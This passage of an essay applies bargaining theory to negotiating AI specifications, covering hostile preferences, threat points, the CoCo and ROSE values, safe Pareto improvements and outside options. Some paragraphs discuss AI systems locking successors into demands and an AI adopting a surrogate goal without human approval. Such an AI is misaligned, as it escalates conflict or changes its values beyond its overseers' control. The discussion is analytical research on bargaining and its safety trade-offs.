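It is unclear how common such people are. The reader cited a survey in which over 20% of respondents said they would take a punch so that somebody they disliked received two. Taken literally, this implies a *k* of at least one half towards that person, which would still leave room for a deal. Over 16% said they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. But people can agree with a statement like this without having to act on it, and fanatics and heretics regularly trade with each other.

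Cederborg answered that trading with heretics is different from letting an unethical AI decide the fate of the world. Someone called Bob might regard any AI that leaves heretics unpunished as unethical, and consider a world under its control worse than one without AI, however much cake he got. Bob only has to rank every such world below the baseline. He doesn't need an infinite preference, as the reader first suspected he would. In the cake example, an objection worth more than twenty cakes would be enough.

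The reader conceded that if people like Bob exist, nothing would be a Pareto improvement over a world without superintelligence. The reader then suggested a different baseline, in which the AI already exists but does nothing, so that Bob couldn't object to its existence. Cederborg replied with a second Bob, who objects only once the AI acts, because he doesn't consider an AI that never acts to be in charge of anything. The reader found this Bob less convincing. This second Bob does seem less likely to exist, but in a population of billions one might be enough.

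Agreement can be impossible even without hostility. Cederborg described two followers of ancient Egyptian religion who wish nobody harm but care about the same pile of stones. One believes that anyone who can use the stones to rebuild an older temple must do so, while the other believes they belong in a newer one. Each would rather have no AI than one that builds the wrong temple. Most people would happily accept either temple, but no policy satisfies both followers.

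Cederborg concluded in 2025 that limiting a parliament to Pareto improvements is incoherent, because any action by a powerful AI, including inaction, makes somebody worse off. That conclusion is too strong for davidad's 2022 proposal, in which stakeholders can keep the baseline by voting against deployment. If no Pareto improvement exists, they don't deploy, which is safe if nobody else deploys something worse. The drawback is that every uncompromising person has a veto. A negotiation among a grid operator, some hospitals and a few districts could easily include no such person, but one that includes all of humanity very probably would have at least one.

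Another problem with leaving out only the people whom no offer can satisfy is that it would favour hostile people whom the others can just barely satisfy, as Cederborg pointed out. These hostile people would resemble the fanatic in the last row of the cake table, who gets 18.2 of the twenty new cakes. The people left out would also lose the protection of the floor, so the remaining parties could agree to a policy that hurts them.

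### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's own remedy changes which preferences the AI counts. A preference about another person counts only if it expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or if that person would approve of counting it. In the 100-person example, the wish to punish others is not counted, since none of the 99 would approve of it. If the hostile person then wants only a good life, the draw gives everyone 1.

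One difficulty is deciding which preferences are about a person. Suppose the residents in the grid dispute want the operator to pay a fine whenever it exceeds the blackout limit. This preference is about the operator but doesn't express concern for its wellbeing, and the operator wouldn't approve of it. The residents could argue that they only want reliable electricity and that the fine is a means to it, but a solver would have to distinguish them from residents who enjoy seeing the operator punished. Cederborg acknowledged that the idea is badly underspecified, with many borderline cases, and called it necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

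Ignoring hostile preferences also gives up the guarantee that every party gains by its own standards. If the ten people in the cake example ignore the fanatic's hostility, they get two new cakes each. The fanatic counts this as a loss of 16 points, because the heretics receive eighteen cakes between them, and would have good reason to oppose the agreement and, if able, obstruct it. Ignoring the hostility still seems much better than giving the fanatic eleven cakes, but it requires a moral judgement that the bargaining formula doesn't provide.

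### Kosoy's two-stage bargain

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to keep hostile preferences out of the fallback without discarding them altogether. Her proposal starts from the outcome in which everyone dies, which she assumes would happen if nobody built a safe AI. Bargaining directly from that outcome would guarantee each person only something better than death, which is weak protection for someone whom millions of people want to hurt.

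Kosoy therefore bargains twice. Let *x*ᵢ stand for person *i*'s experiences, *x*₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and *y* for whatever people care about but nobody experiences directly. The first bargain replaces each utility function *u*ᵢ with a "denosed" version, which removes its nosiness:

$$(D_i u_i)(x_i, x_{-i}, y) = \max_{x'} u_i(x_i, x', y)$$

This modified utility scores an outcome as if everyone else's experiences were already exactly what person *i* wanted. A fanatic has no reason to ask for torture, because the formula treats that wish as satisfied whatever happens. The parties first find a bargaining solution for these modified utilities, with everyone's death as the fallback. They then score that solution with their original utilities and use those scores as the fallback for a second bargain, in which all their preferences count.

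In the cake example, the first bargain is among ten people who care only about their own experiences. If they all rate death equally, they get two new cakes each and no torture. Under the original utilities, each heretic gains 2 and the fanatic loses 16. The second bargain leaves the division unchanged, because the fanatic can gain only if a heretic loses. The fanatic gets two cakes, instead of the eleven that bargaining directly from the status quo would give.

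The second stage still allows trades that benefit both sides. In Kosoy's example, two people each have a private world containing something that the other finds repulsive but that matters little to its owner. They would agree to remove both things.

Denosing doesn't work as well when one person's experiences include another's. A reader asked about somebody who wants to experience a perfect simulation of an enemy's suffering from the inside. The suffering would then be part of the user's own experiences, which the formula leaves unchanged. Kosoy hoped that a more advanced theory of how minds relate to the physical world would solve this, but acknowledged that the theory had unresolved problems. Denosing also protects only people alive when the AI is launched, so someone could still ask for new people to be created for them to dominate. Kosoy accepted that this would be bad, but considered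 it better than extinction.

Bob's objection to an unethical AI also remains after the first stage, because it concerns who controls the world rather than what anybody experiences. Using everyone's death as the disagreement point does make it harder for him to block an agreement, since he would have to prefer extinction to an AI that leaves heretics alone. For people who do prefer extinction, Kosoy suggested a stronger version that also treats *y* as already ideal. But a test for people too willing to accept extinction could also apply to altruists who fear a future full of suffering. Kosoy was willing to apply the stronger version to those who would truly hold to that position, and thought there were few of them.

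### Excluding hostile preferences

The economist John Harsanyi had defended a simpler remedy in 1977, arguing that utilitarians should disregard sadism, envy, resentment and malice altogether. Under utilitarianism, people should care about others out of goodwill, and it would be strange if that goodwill required them to help one person hurt another. Harsanyi's view excludes only a person's hostile preferences, so the person remains a member of the moral community and keeps a claim to food, safety and everything else people want for themselves.

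Applied to bargaining, Harsanyi's rule would remove hostile preferences from both the fallback and the gains. This is easy for the fanatic with the cakes, whose utility function separates cake from malice, but real preferences are rarely so easy to separate. In Cederborg's example, George wants heretics to receive a particular treatment because he thinks the universe would be better arranged that way. He doesn't ask for suffering, even if suffering is the predictable result. Removing every preference that refers to another person would remove George's, but it would also remove sympathy, and the two Egyptians would still fight over the stones.

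The Fallback CEV on the Arbital page uses a different test to exclude people's hostile side, discarding any part of an extrapolated person that would act without caring about others' welfare if given unchecked power. People whose wishes the AI ignores for this reason have little reason to complain of unfairness, since they would have done the same to everyone else. However, the procedure runs only if the project's contributors would reject the first result, so its protection of ordinary people from fanatics depends on a veto that only the contributors have.

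People negotiating a safety specification can also limit the harm that any policy may do before they start bargaining. davidad's post already required that plans not violate "the natural boundaries of humans", and suggested restricting the AI system to bounded tasks with a shutdown timer. In the 100-person example, if a hostile dictator could do no worse than −50, an ordinary person's fallback would be 0.49, and it would drop below 0 only if the dictator could inflict more than 99 units of harm. Nobody has to judge whose preferences are hostile for the limit to work, but the parties have to agree on it first, and Gregg and Jeff would presumably refuse.

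## Threats made to shift the fallback

The agreement depends on the fallback, so even a party that isn't hostile can gain by threatening harm if the talks fail, though it may hope never to carry out the threat. In the grid example, the fallback was a forecast about old equipment. But if the parties can influence what happens without a deal, each has a reason to make that outcome worse, as long as it gets worse mainly for the other side.

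### Nash's threat game

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended bargaining theory to cases where parties can use threats to shift the fallback. In the first stage of the model, each party commits to a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats together determine the fallback, or threat point. In the second stage, the parties make their demands and end up with the Nash solution for that fallback. Each party therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the agreement.

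Suppose the grid operator commits to stop repairing the oldest residential lines if the talks fail. The residents' payoff in a breakdown would fall from 0.1 to 0, and the operator's would fall from 0.6 to 0.55 because it would lose revenue from those lines. But the agreement would then give the residents 0.387 instead of 0.40 and the operator 0.85 instead of 0.84, so the operator would gain 0.01 by making its own fallback worse.

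A small threat helps the operator if the harm it would do to the operator, divided by the harm it would do to the residents, is below the frontier's rate of exchange, which is 0.8 here. An earlier section showed that fallbacks of (0.1, 0.6) and (0, 0.52) lead to the same agreement. A threat that would lower the residents' fallback by 0.1 and the operator's by 0.08 therefore gains the operator nothing, but it would help if the operator's fallback fell by less than 0.08.

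The residents can make threats too. Suppose they could withhold payments after a breakdown. This would lower the operator's payoff by 0.1 and leave the residents' payoff unchanged, because legal fees would use up their savings.

| Threats | Fallback (R, O) | Agreement (R, O) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.400, 0.840 |
| Operator stops repairs | 0, 0.55 | 0.387, 0.850 |
| Residents withhold payments | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.443, 0.804 |
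| Both | 0, 0.45 | 0.428, 0.817 |

Each party does better by making its threat, whatever the other does, so both make one. As a result, the residents do better and the operator does worse than if nobody had threatened anything. The operator would do worse still by dropping its threat, getting 0.804 instead of 0.817.

Every agreement lies on the Pareto frontier, so when there are two parties, any threat that helps one hurts the other. Choosing threats is therefore a purely competitive game with unique equilibrium payoffs, as Kalai and Kalai (2011) note in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*. Treutlein suspects that with three or more parties, the equilibrium payoffs can stop being unique.

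### Binding oneself to a threat

If the talks fail, the operator will want to keep repairing the lines, because repairing them gives it 0.6 and stopping gives it 0.55. The residents know this, so the threat works only if the operator can commit in advance to stopping repairs.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, made the ability to bind oneself the core of bargaining power. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 can convince the seller that $16,000 is the limit by signing an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes any higher. The seller can then only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller has to be able to see the bet, but can also pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling also describes an agent whose board has set a maximum price and cannot meet again for months.

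Schelling's buyer commits to a demand rather than to what they will do if talks fail, but the same devices work for both kinds of commitment. The operator could sign a contract that dismisses its repair crews on the day the talks fail, with a penalty for rehiring them.

Later work makes the commitment assumption somewhat easier to accept. Mao (1993) let the parties choose whether to bind themselves to their threats and got essentially Nash's result for two parties, though not always for more. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, applied the model to a long-running relationship and found enforcement much less problematic than in a single encounter.

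Even a credible threat can make the talks collapse, in which case the operator falls from 0.84 to 0.55 and the residents fall from 0.40 to 0. A successful threat gains the operator only 0.01, so it isn't worth making if it adds more than about a one-in-thirty chance of collapse.

Breakdowns can happen even when each side knows exactly what the other wants. In Schelling's example, two people bargain by letter, and each letter binds its writer once signed. They may sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes the same danger in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and only later verify what the other had done.

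AI systems may be able to make commitments that people cannot, for example by delegating to a successor whose instructions others can audit. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) includes the contents of a jointly trained successor's model specification among the things AI systems might bargain over. In this model, an agent may close its communication channels so that a rival gains nothing by committing first. Schelling had noticed the same advantage in being unable to receive messages.

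### Worse off than without any talks

Bargaining from the threat point guarantees each party at least what it would get if both carried out their threats. This guarantee is weak, because bargaining can still leave a party worse off than if both had pursued their own interests and never bargained, as an example from Treutlein shows. In the example, the first party chooses the row and gets the first payoff, and the second chooses the column.

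| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Bottom | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Bottom is always better for the first party, and the second party's best reply is Middle, so without bargaining they get (3, 3). This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither party gains by changing its own choice. If they bargain with (3, 3) as the fallback, the Nash bargaining solution is (4, 4).

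If the parties can choose threats, the second party threatens to play Right, which would lower its own payoff by 1 point and the first party's by 6. The first party's best choice is still Bottom, so the threat point is (−3, 2) and the Nash solution becomes (2.5, 4.75). The first party gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would have had if nobody had proposed talks. It cannot get the 3 back by walking out, because the second party has already committed to Right.

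Treutlein doubts that threat points are appropriate for people, who often cannot make credible commitments. Treutlein also thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion, and so should not use a threat as the baseline for measuring gains. That policy seems right if the other side learns of it before committing to a threat, but it doesn't help a party whose opponent has already committed.

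### The CoCo value

When the parties can pay each other, threat bargaining has a simple formula. Kalai and Kalai show that the main solutions, including those of Nash and Raiffa, then all agree. They call the common answer the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. Let *A* and *B* be the tables of the two parties' payoffs in money. The value is

$$\text{maxmax}\left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right) + \text{minmax}\left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right)$$

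The first term gives each party half of the largest total they can earn together. The second is a payment from the strategically weaker party to the stronger one, equal to half the lead the stronger party would have if each tried to get as far ahead of the other as possible.

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between the beach, which has 200 customers, and the airport, which has 80. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

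| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The vendors' largest combined total is $680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, so each starts with half, $340. In the contest both go to the beach, where vendor 1 leads by $200. Half of that lead, $100, is added to vendor 1's share and subtracted from vendor 2's, which gives CoCo values of $440 and $240. In practice vendor 1 takes the beach, earns $600 and pays vendor 2 $160 to work at the airport.

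Suppose vendor 2 acquires a stink bomb that can ruin $200 of vendor 1's sales at no cost to vendor 2. In the imaginary contest, vendor 2 now sets it off, which erases vendor 1's lead and changes the value to $340 each. Vendor 2 gains $100 a day without actually using the bomb. If vendor 1 responds by buying an identical bomb, the value returns to $440 and $240, and both vendors are poorer by the price of a bomb.

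In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor states the general rule that if you gain an option that you don't care about and that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500. Under such a rule, a grid operator would profit from installing switches that could black out single streets, even if it never meant to use them. The problem also arises with more than two parties, and *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2021) axiomatises a value for any number of players that explicitly reflects their ability to threaten one another.

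Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value from five axioms. Diffractor blames the axiom that gaining an option can never lower a party's value. Kalai and Kalai consider it natural for an arbitrator to reward parties for revealing more options, since this helps the arbitrator find the largest total. Nash's axioms for the threat game include a similar one, that restricting a party's strategies cannot help that party.

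Diffractor's counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If that driver had a steering wheel, the opponent would start demanding a turn at going straight. It makes sense to make concessions to someone who can't avoid causing harm, but much less sense if they could easily choose not to.

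### Kinder fallbacks

Diffractor's first remedy is to require that the fallback be an equilibrium, where each party's conduct is its best response to the other's, and to split the surplus from there. Diffractor proposes this because a party chooses its CoCo threat only when it expects the other side to give in, and would regret the choice if talks failed.

In Treutlein's game this rules out Right, so the parties return to (4, 4). In the grid dispute it rules out stopping repairs, because an operator facing an actual breakdown would prefer 0.6 to 0.55. The vendors' ordinary equilibrium, with both at the beach, already gives the CoCo value of $440 and $240, and the stink bomb no longer changes that value if setting it off costs vendor 2 even a cent.

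Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria to Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the parties coordinate using a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by disobeying it. Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute, and a mixture of any two is also a correlated equilibrium.

Two problems remain, as Diffractor admits. A game usually has many correlated equilibria, and the proposal gives no rule for choosing one. For instance, if vendor 2 neither gains nor loses by setting off the stink bomb, there is an equilibrium with the explosion and one without. Also, with three or more parties, any group's fallback depends on whether the outsiders cooperate, fight each other or form groups of their own.

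One reader objected that a driver in Chicken can adopt a policy of going straight whenever bargaining fails, and that this may be the best policy to have. The same reader worried that parties would change their preferences before the talks to get a better equilibrium.

The second worry is serious for the grid. Suppose the operator signs a contract under which it forfeits 0.1 if it continues repairs after a breakdown. Continuing is then worth 0.5 to the operator and stopping is worth 0.55, so stopping really is its best response. The fallback is (0, 0.55) again, and the threat works as before. This is the same tactic as Schelling's bet on the house, and a rule based only on each party's incentives after the breakdown cannot detect it.

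### The ROSE value

Diffractor later gave up on finding a single natural fallback and proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It works as follows for two parties who can pay each other.

1. A fair draw decides who moves first.
2. The first mover commits to an action, assuming that the other will respond selfishly. It then pays the other just enough to do whatever makes the total largest, given that action.
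3. The second mover proposes the best joint plan overall, guarantees the first mover what it would have made in step 2, and keeps the rest.
4. Each party's value is its average over the two possible orders.

If vendor 1 moves first, it takes the beach. Vendor 2 would earn $100 by joining it there, so vendor 1 tops up vendor 2's airport earnings to $100 and keeps $580. If vendor 2 moves first, it also takes the beach. Vendor 1 could earn $300 by joining it or $240 at the airport, so vendor 2 pays vendor 1 $60 to go to the airport and keeps $140. Vendor 1 then proposes that they swap places, which raises their total earnings to $680. It guarantees vendor 2 the $140 and keeps $540. Averaged over the two orders, vendor 1 gets $560 and vendor 2 gets $120.

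A stink bomb that spoils $200 of vendor 1's sales wherever vendor 1 goes now gives vendor 2 no bargaining advantage. It lowers what vendor 1 can earn by responding selfishly, but it lowers the total to be shared by the same amount, so vendor 2 can still extract only $140. Diffractor proves this for any button that unconditionally destroys other players' utility, however much it destroys. Every player also gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone, and the payoffs add up to the largest possible total.

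Conditional threats still work, which is why Diffractor calls the rule threat-resistant rather than threat-proof. If the bomb goes off only when vendor 1 comes to the beach, vendor 1 will go to the airport without being paid. Vendor 2 then keeps $200 instead of $140, and vendor 2's ROSE value rises from $120 to $150. A bomb that destroys $60 of sales is enough. A stronger one adds nothing, because the ROSE value never credits a player with more than its best payoff in the original game, which is $200 for vendor 2.

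A drawback of this is that vendor 2 gets half as much as under the CoCo value, even though the original game contained no threats. Diffractor has fully proved uniqueness only for cases where one party can do nothing but pay, and has not proved that a ROSE solution always exists when money is unavailable.

When the parties cannot pay each other, the rule measures how far each falls short of the most it could ask for, which is its best outcome that leaves the other at its fallback. At a ROSE point, these shortfalls are equal when converted at the rate at which one party's payoff trades for the other's along the frontier. In the grid example, the residents could ask for at most 0.632 and the operator for at most 0.99. The ROSE point gives the residents 0.429 and the operator 0.816.

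Under this rule, the operator loses 0.016 by threatening to stop repairs. The most it could ask for rises only from 0.99 to 1, while the most the residents could ask for rises from 0.632 to 0.671, because the operator would now settle for less. The agreement moves to (0.447, 0.80). A threat that did not hurt the operator would still gain it about 0.007, compared with 0.027 under the Nash solution.

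A ROSE point is always better for both parties than a coin toss for the right to dictate, where the winner must leave the loser at least as well off as the loser's fallback. But some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, and the parties would then have to bargain over which to use. Diffractor suggests applying the rule again to that dispute.

### Making breakdowns cheaper

Another approach is to assume that parties will make threats and to limit the damage if they carry them out. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda is about getting AI systems to use it.

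Suppose the grid operator has threatened to stop repairs and insists on 0.85. The residents insist on 0.40, which would leave the operator at most 0.84, so the talks fail. If both sides had agreed beforehand to keep the grid running normally if talks failed, they would now get (0.1, 0.6) instead of (0, 0.55). The agreement would also have required them to bargain as if the harsher outcome still applied. Without that condition, the operator's threat would lose its force, and the operator would have no reason to sign.

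Safe Pareto improvements of this kind don't change either side's bargaining power. The Center counts this as a strength, since nobody has to agree on what a fair deal is and neither side becomes easier to exploit. The residents may disagree, since they still get 0.387 instead of 0.40 if the talks succeed. Anyone who shares John Rawls's view that threat advantage is no basis for justice will also object to that result.

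The agenda describes two main forms. One is renegotiation, as in the grid example, where the parties keep their demands but replace the conflict with something less destructive, such as honouring the result of a simulated war. The other is a surrogate goal. The residents' negotiating AI could come to care about something harmless, such as whether a particular fountain stays lit, and give in to threats against the fountain exactly as readily as to threats against the power supply. If threatening the fountain is slightly easier for the operator, it will do that instead, and if the negotiation fails, only the fountain will lose power.

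One obstacle to self-interested parties adopting such an arrangement resembles moral hazard in insurance. If a breakdown does less harm, the operator may demand more, and the residents, expecting this, may refuse to take part. The agenda considers two conditions that might reassure them. Participation independence requires a party to make the same demands it would make if its counterpart had refused to join. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would make if it had known of that refusal in advance. A party that demands 60% whether or not the other side joins meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the other side wouldn't join. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

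The parties may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which recreates the bargaining problem they were trying to soften. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each party would individually choose the same one and end up no worse off than if it had given in completely. Their result assumes that the parties commit at the same time, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents, and don't expect to be punished for offering the improvement. The agenda lists all three as assumptions to relax or test, and notes that one of the algorithms needs repair because it invites exploitation.

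AI developers could also rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, a seemingly prudent ban on an AI system ever changing its goals without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when it could not reach anyone to ask. The Center proposes an exception for that case, but this seems risky to write into a safety specification because a verifier would have to distinguish adopting a surrogate goal from every other change of values.

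### Fixing the fallback by rule

Somebody designs the procedure for negotiating an AI specification, which gives the negotiators an advantage that vendors and nations lack. Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011) quotes a distinction by Harsanyi and Selten between variable threats, which the parties choose, and fixed threats, where the situation itself determines what happens without agreement. A designer can try to turn variable threats into fixed ones by writing the fallback into the rules.

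This is hardest with the status quo. If the fallback is an accurate forecast of life without a deal, and the operator really has committed to stop repairs, then the fallback is (0, 0.55). The designer could instead forecast from a date before the talks began, or assume that everyone would keep acting in their ordinary interest. An operator that expected the talks could let repairs lapse before that date, though it would then suffer the effects of the neglect. Someone would also have to decide whether the operator cut its repair budget as a threat or to save money. Leaving for a better alternative, such as a rival's controller, isn't this kind of threat.

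Threats about conduct after a breakdown don't affect the random dictator fallback if the winner can choose freely, because the calculation uses only the parties' favourite policies. They can affect davidad's restricted version, in which the winner must leave everyone at least as well off as under the status quo, because they can change that minimum. Threats gain less under this version than when the status quo itself is the fallback. Stopping repairs raises the operator's agreed payoff by about 0.002 instead of 0.01.

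When the fallback is the worst case, a party can shift it without making a threat, because the worst case includes anything the party is able to do, even if it would never do it. Suppose the operator acquires equipment that makes a new outcome possible, one that the residents rate at −1. The fallback drops from (0, 0) to (−1, 0), and the agreement moves from (0.577, 0.667) to (0.333, 0.889). The stink bomb works the same way, except that here the operator doesn't have to make a credible commitment. The designer can prevent this by fixing the list of feasible outcomes before anyone can add to it.

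A party that can't shift the fallback with threats can still dispute the forecast if the fallback is the status quo, or split into several parties to raise its odds of being drawn if the fallback is a random dictator. It can also misstate what it wants. Under a random dictator, this works against the party if the draw actually takes place, because the winner gets whatever it named, but if the draw is only an input to a formula, naming a favourite that is harsher on the others can get the party a better agreement.

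Parties can also aim a threat at the procedure. Suppose the rules fix the fallback at (0.1, 0.6), the solver proposes (0.40, 0.84), and the operator has publicly bound itself to reject anything below 0.85. Giving the operator 0.85 would leave the residents with 0.387, which they prefer to 0.1, so they may join the operator in asking the designer to reopen the calculation. If the designer can do that, the threat succeeds. The designer therefore needs to be able to bind itself, as Schelling described negotiators doing. Schelling imagined institutions whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. A body that settled many specifications could perhaps acquire such a reputation, but one set up to settle a single specification would have none to protect.

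## Outside options

A party that makes no threats may still be able to leave. The grid operator, for example, could abandon its talks with the residents and buy a controller elsewhere. A party's outside option is what it would get by leaving for good. This can differ from what it gets while the talks continue. Economists often ignored the difference and used the value of leaving as the fallback in the Nash formula. Work in the 1980s showed that this can greatly overstate the power of a party that has an outside option.

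### Waiting, breaking off and walking out

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes three ways talks can fail. The parties may argue forever. An outside event may end the talks, for example if a regulator cancels the project. Or one party may walk out and take the best deal it can find elsewhere.

The right fallback depends on why the parties want to settle. If delay hurts them, the fallback is what they get during the deadlock. If they mainly fear that something will end the talks, the fallback is what they would get after the talks ended. The value of walking out isn't the fallback in either case. In a strike over wages, the fallback is the income the firm and the workers have during the strike, not what the workers could earn in other jobs.

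When the parties mainly want to avoid delay, patience also gives a party bargaining power. Suppose the operator and the residents are dividing a fixed total and can exchange offers very quickly. If a year's delay reduces the deal's value by 5% for the operator and 10% for the residents, the operator gets about two thirds of the total. When the parties mainly worry that the talks will be interrupted, patience gives no such advantage and the ordinary Nash solution applies.

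### Taking turns to make offers

These results come from a model in which two parties take turns. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. Suppose they are dividing a total of 1, and each round of delay reduces its value by 10%. A party that refuses an offer can propose next, so it will accept only an offer worth at least as much to it as proposing in the next round. If the proposer keeps *x*, the other party must therefore get 0.9*x*. The two shares add up to 1, so the proposer gets 0.526 and the other party 0.474. The other party accepts the first offer, and as the rounds get shorter both shares approach one half.

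The responding party may also be able to leave after refusing an offer. If leaving is worth 0.4, the party would rather stay and make a counter-offer, which is worth 0.474, so the proposer still offers 0.474. If leaving is worth 0.6, the proposer has to offer 0.6 but no more. This is the outside option principle, which Binmore and Rubinstein worked out with Asher Wolinsky in 1986. An outside option matters only if it beats what the party would get anyway, and then the party gets exactly the value of the option.

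The same principle applies to the grid. The old equipment gives the residents 0.1 and the operator 0.6, both during the talks and if a regulator cancels the project. Suppose each refusal brings a 10% risk of cancellation. If the residents make the first offer, they get 0.416 and the operator gets 0.827. If the operator makes it, the residents get 0.384 and the operator gets 0.852. The product of the two parties' gains over (0.1, 0.6) is the same in both agreements, so they lie on either side of the Nash solution, where that product is largest. At a 1% risk, the residents get 0.402 if they go first and 0.398 if they go second. As the risk approaches zero, both agreements converge on the Nash solution, (0.40, 0.84).

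Suppose the operator could also get 0.75 by leaving. It expects at least 0.827 if it stays, so a threat to leave isn't credible and the agreement doesn't change. If it could get 0.90 by leaving, the residents would have to offer it 0.90. That would leave them with 0.316, which is still much better than the old equipment.

| Operator's outside option | Agreement under the principle (R, O) | Result of using the option as the fallback (R, O) |
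|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.84 | 0.40, 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.40, 0.84 | 0.324, 0.895 |
| 0.90 | 0.316, 0.90 | 0.219, 0.952 |

In the second row, the mistake costs the residents 0.076 and rewards the operator for an option it would never use.

A solver can avoid the mistake by taking two numbers from each party, the deadlock payoff *d*ᵢ and the outside option *e*ᵢ. It then maximises the usual product, with the outside options as minimums:

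$$\max_{u \in F} \prod_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - d_i) \quad \text{subject to } u_i \ge d_i \text{ and } u_i \ge e_i$$

In the earlier example, where a rival developer's controller worth (0.2, 0.8) served as the fallback, the agreement was (0.33, 0.89). That is correct if the operator would run the rival's controller while negotiating. But if buying the controller would end the talks, it is an outside option, and the agreement stays at (0.40, 0.84) because 0.8 is less than the operator's 0.84. The operator has a reason to lease the controller during the talks, because a lease would turn the outside option into a deadlock payoff.

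Binmore and colleagues were trying to predict what rational negotiators would agree to, and thought the theory had little bearing on what is just or how an arbiter should decide. A designer could reward outside options for other reasons. But the principle shows how much a party needs to be given to keep it from leaving the negotiation, and giving it more than that needs a separate justification.

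### How far the principle holds

Small changes to the procedure can undo the result. In the version above, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade that party to stay. Avner Shaked studied talks in which a party can instead leave after the other side refuses its offer, as a trader might by hanging up the phone. This lets a party attach an ultimatum to its offer. The model then has several equilibria, and the ultimatum is credible in only some of them. If AI systems negotiate for the parties, whoever writes the message protocol decides which of these procedures they follow.

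Private information can make an outside option harmful to its owner. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values a good. Buyers who value it little can show this by responding slowly. If the seller can sell on the open market instead, responding slowly becomes riskier, so these buyers are less able to distinguish themselves from buyers who value the good highly. The high-value buyers then can't all accept the seller's offer immediately, and the seller ends up worse off.

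Laboratory evidence on the principle is mixed. Suppose two people are dividing £10, and one of them could leave with £4 while the other would get nothing. The conventional method treats the £4 as a fallback and predicts that its owner will get £7, which is the £4 plus half of the remaining £6. The outside option principle predicts £5, because an even split already beats £4. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared both kinds of prediction with how people bargained, and found that the principle performed well against the conventional method.

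A later experiment, reported in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993), varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that the talks would end, and who moved first, all in combination. The results largely contradicted the theory's predictions, and the players often wasted part of the available money. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicts, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to differ more between conditions where the predictions differed more. So the theory seems better at predicting which way an outside option moves people than how much they will settle for.

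### Groups that can leave together

With three or more parties, a group may have a better outside option than any of its members. In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group can improve on by leaving. Suppose a seller has one item, worth 3 to one buyer and 1 to another. In the core, the first buyer gets the item for a price between 1 and 3. If the first buyer paid only 0.8, the seller and the second buyer could both do better by trading at 0.9.

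The Nash solution to the three-party grid dispute has a similar weakness. With the parties' minimum bars as fallbacks, it gave the operator 0.623, the hospitals 0.746 and the rural district 0.328. Suppose the operator and the hospitals could install the controller on their own lines and leave the district with its old equipment, worth 0.3 to the district. If they used the loose limit 10% of the time and the strict limit 90%, the operator would get 0.64 and the hospitals 0.92, so both would gain by leaving.

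Adjusting the mixture doesn't help. The operator and the hospitals both prefer the strict limit to the district's cap, so they can do better by leaving together than under any agreement that uses the cap at all. Without the cap, the district gets only 0.2 and refuses. If no other pair can leave together, every outcome in the core excludes the district. A designer who wants to include the district has to remove the other parties' option to leave without it, perhaps by licensing the controller only for the whole region.

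Sometimes the core is empty, meaning that every agreement gives some group a reason to leave. Suppose a developer offers three districts a total discount of £90,000 if any two of them, or all three, sign together. However the three divide the discount, some pair gets £60,000 or less between them. That pair could leave and share £90,000, but the excluded district could then offer one of them a larger share to form a new pair, and so on.

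Whether a stable agreement exists also depends on what a departing group expects the others to do. Treutlein proves that the core is never empty if each party's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everybody's actions, and a departing group expects the worst response the others could make while still pursuing their own interests efficiently. If the group instead expects the others to play an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the core can be empty even when payoffs are additive.

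The earlier case of two firms and their customers shows why. If the customers expect the firms to act separately once they leave, no agreement is stable. If they expect the firms to collude, a stable outcome exists, but it may be the collusion itself, so stability does not show that the customers have been treated well.

### Guarantees or a race

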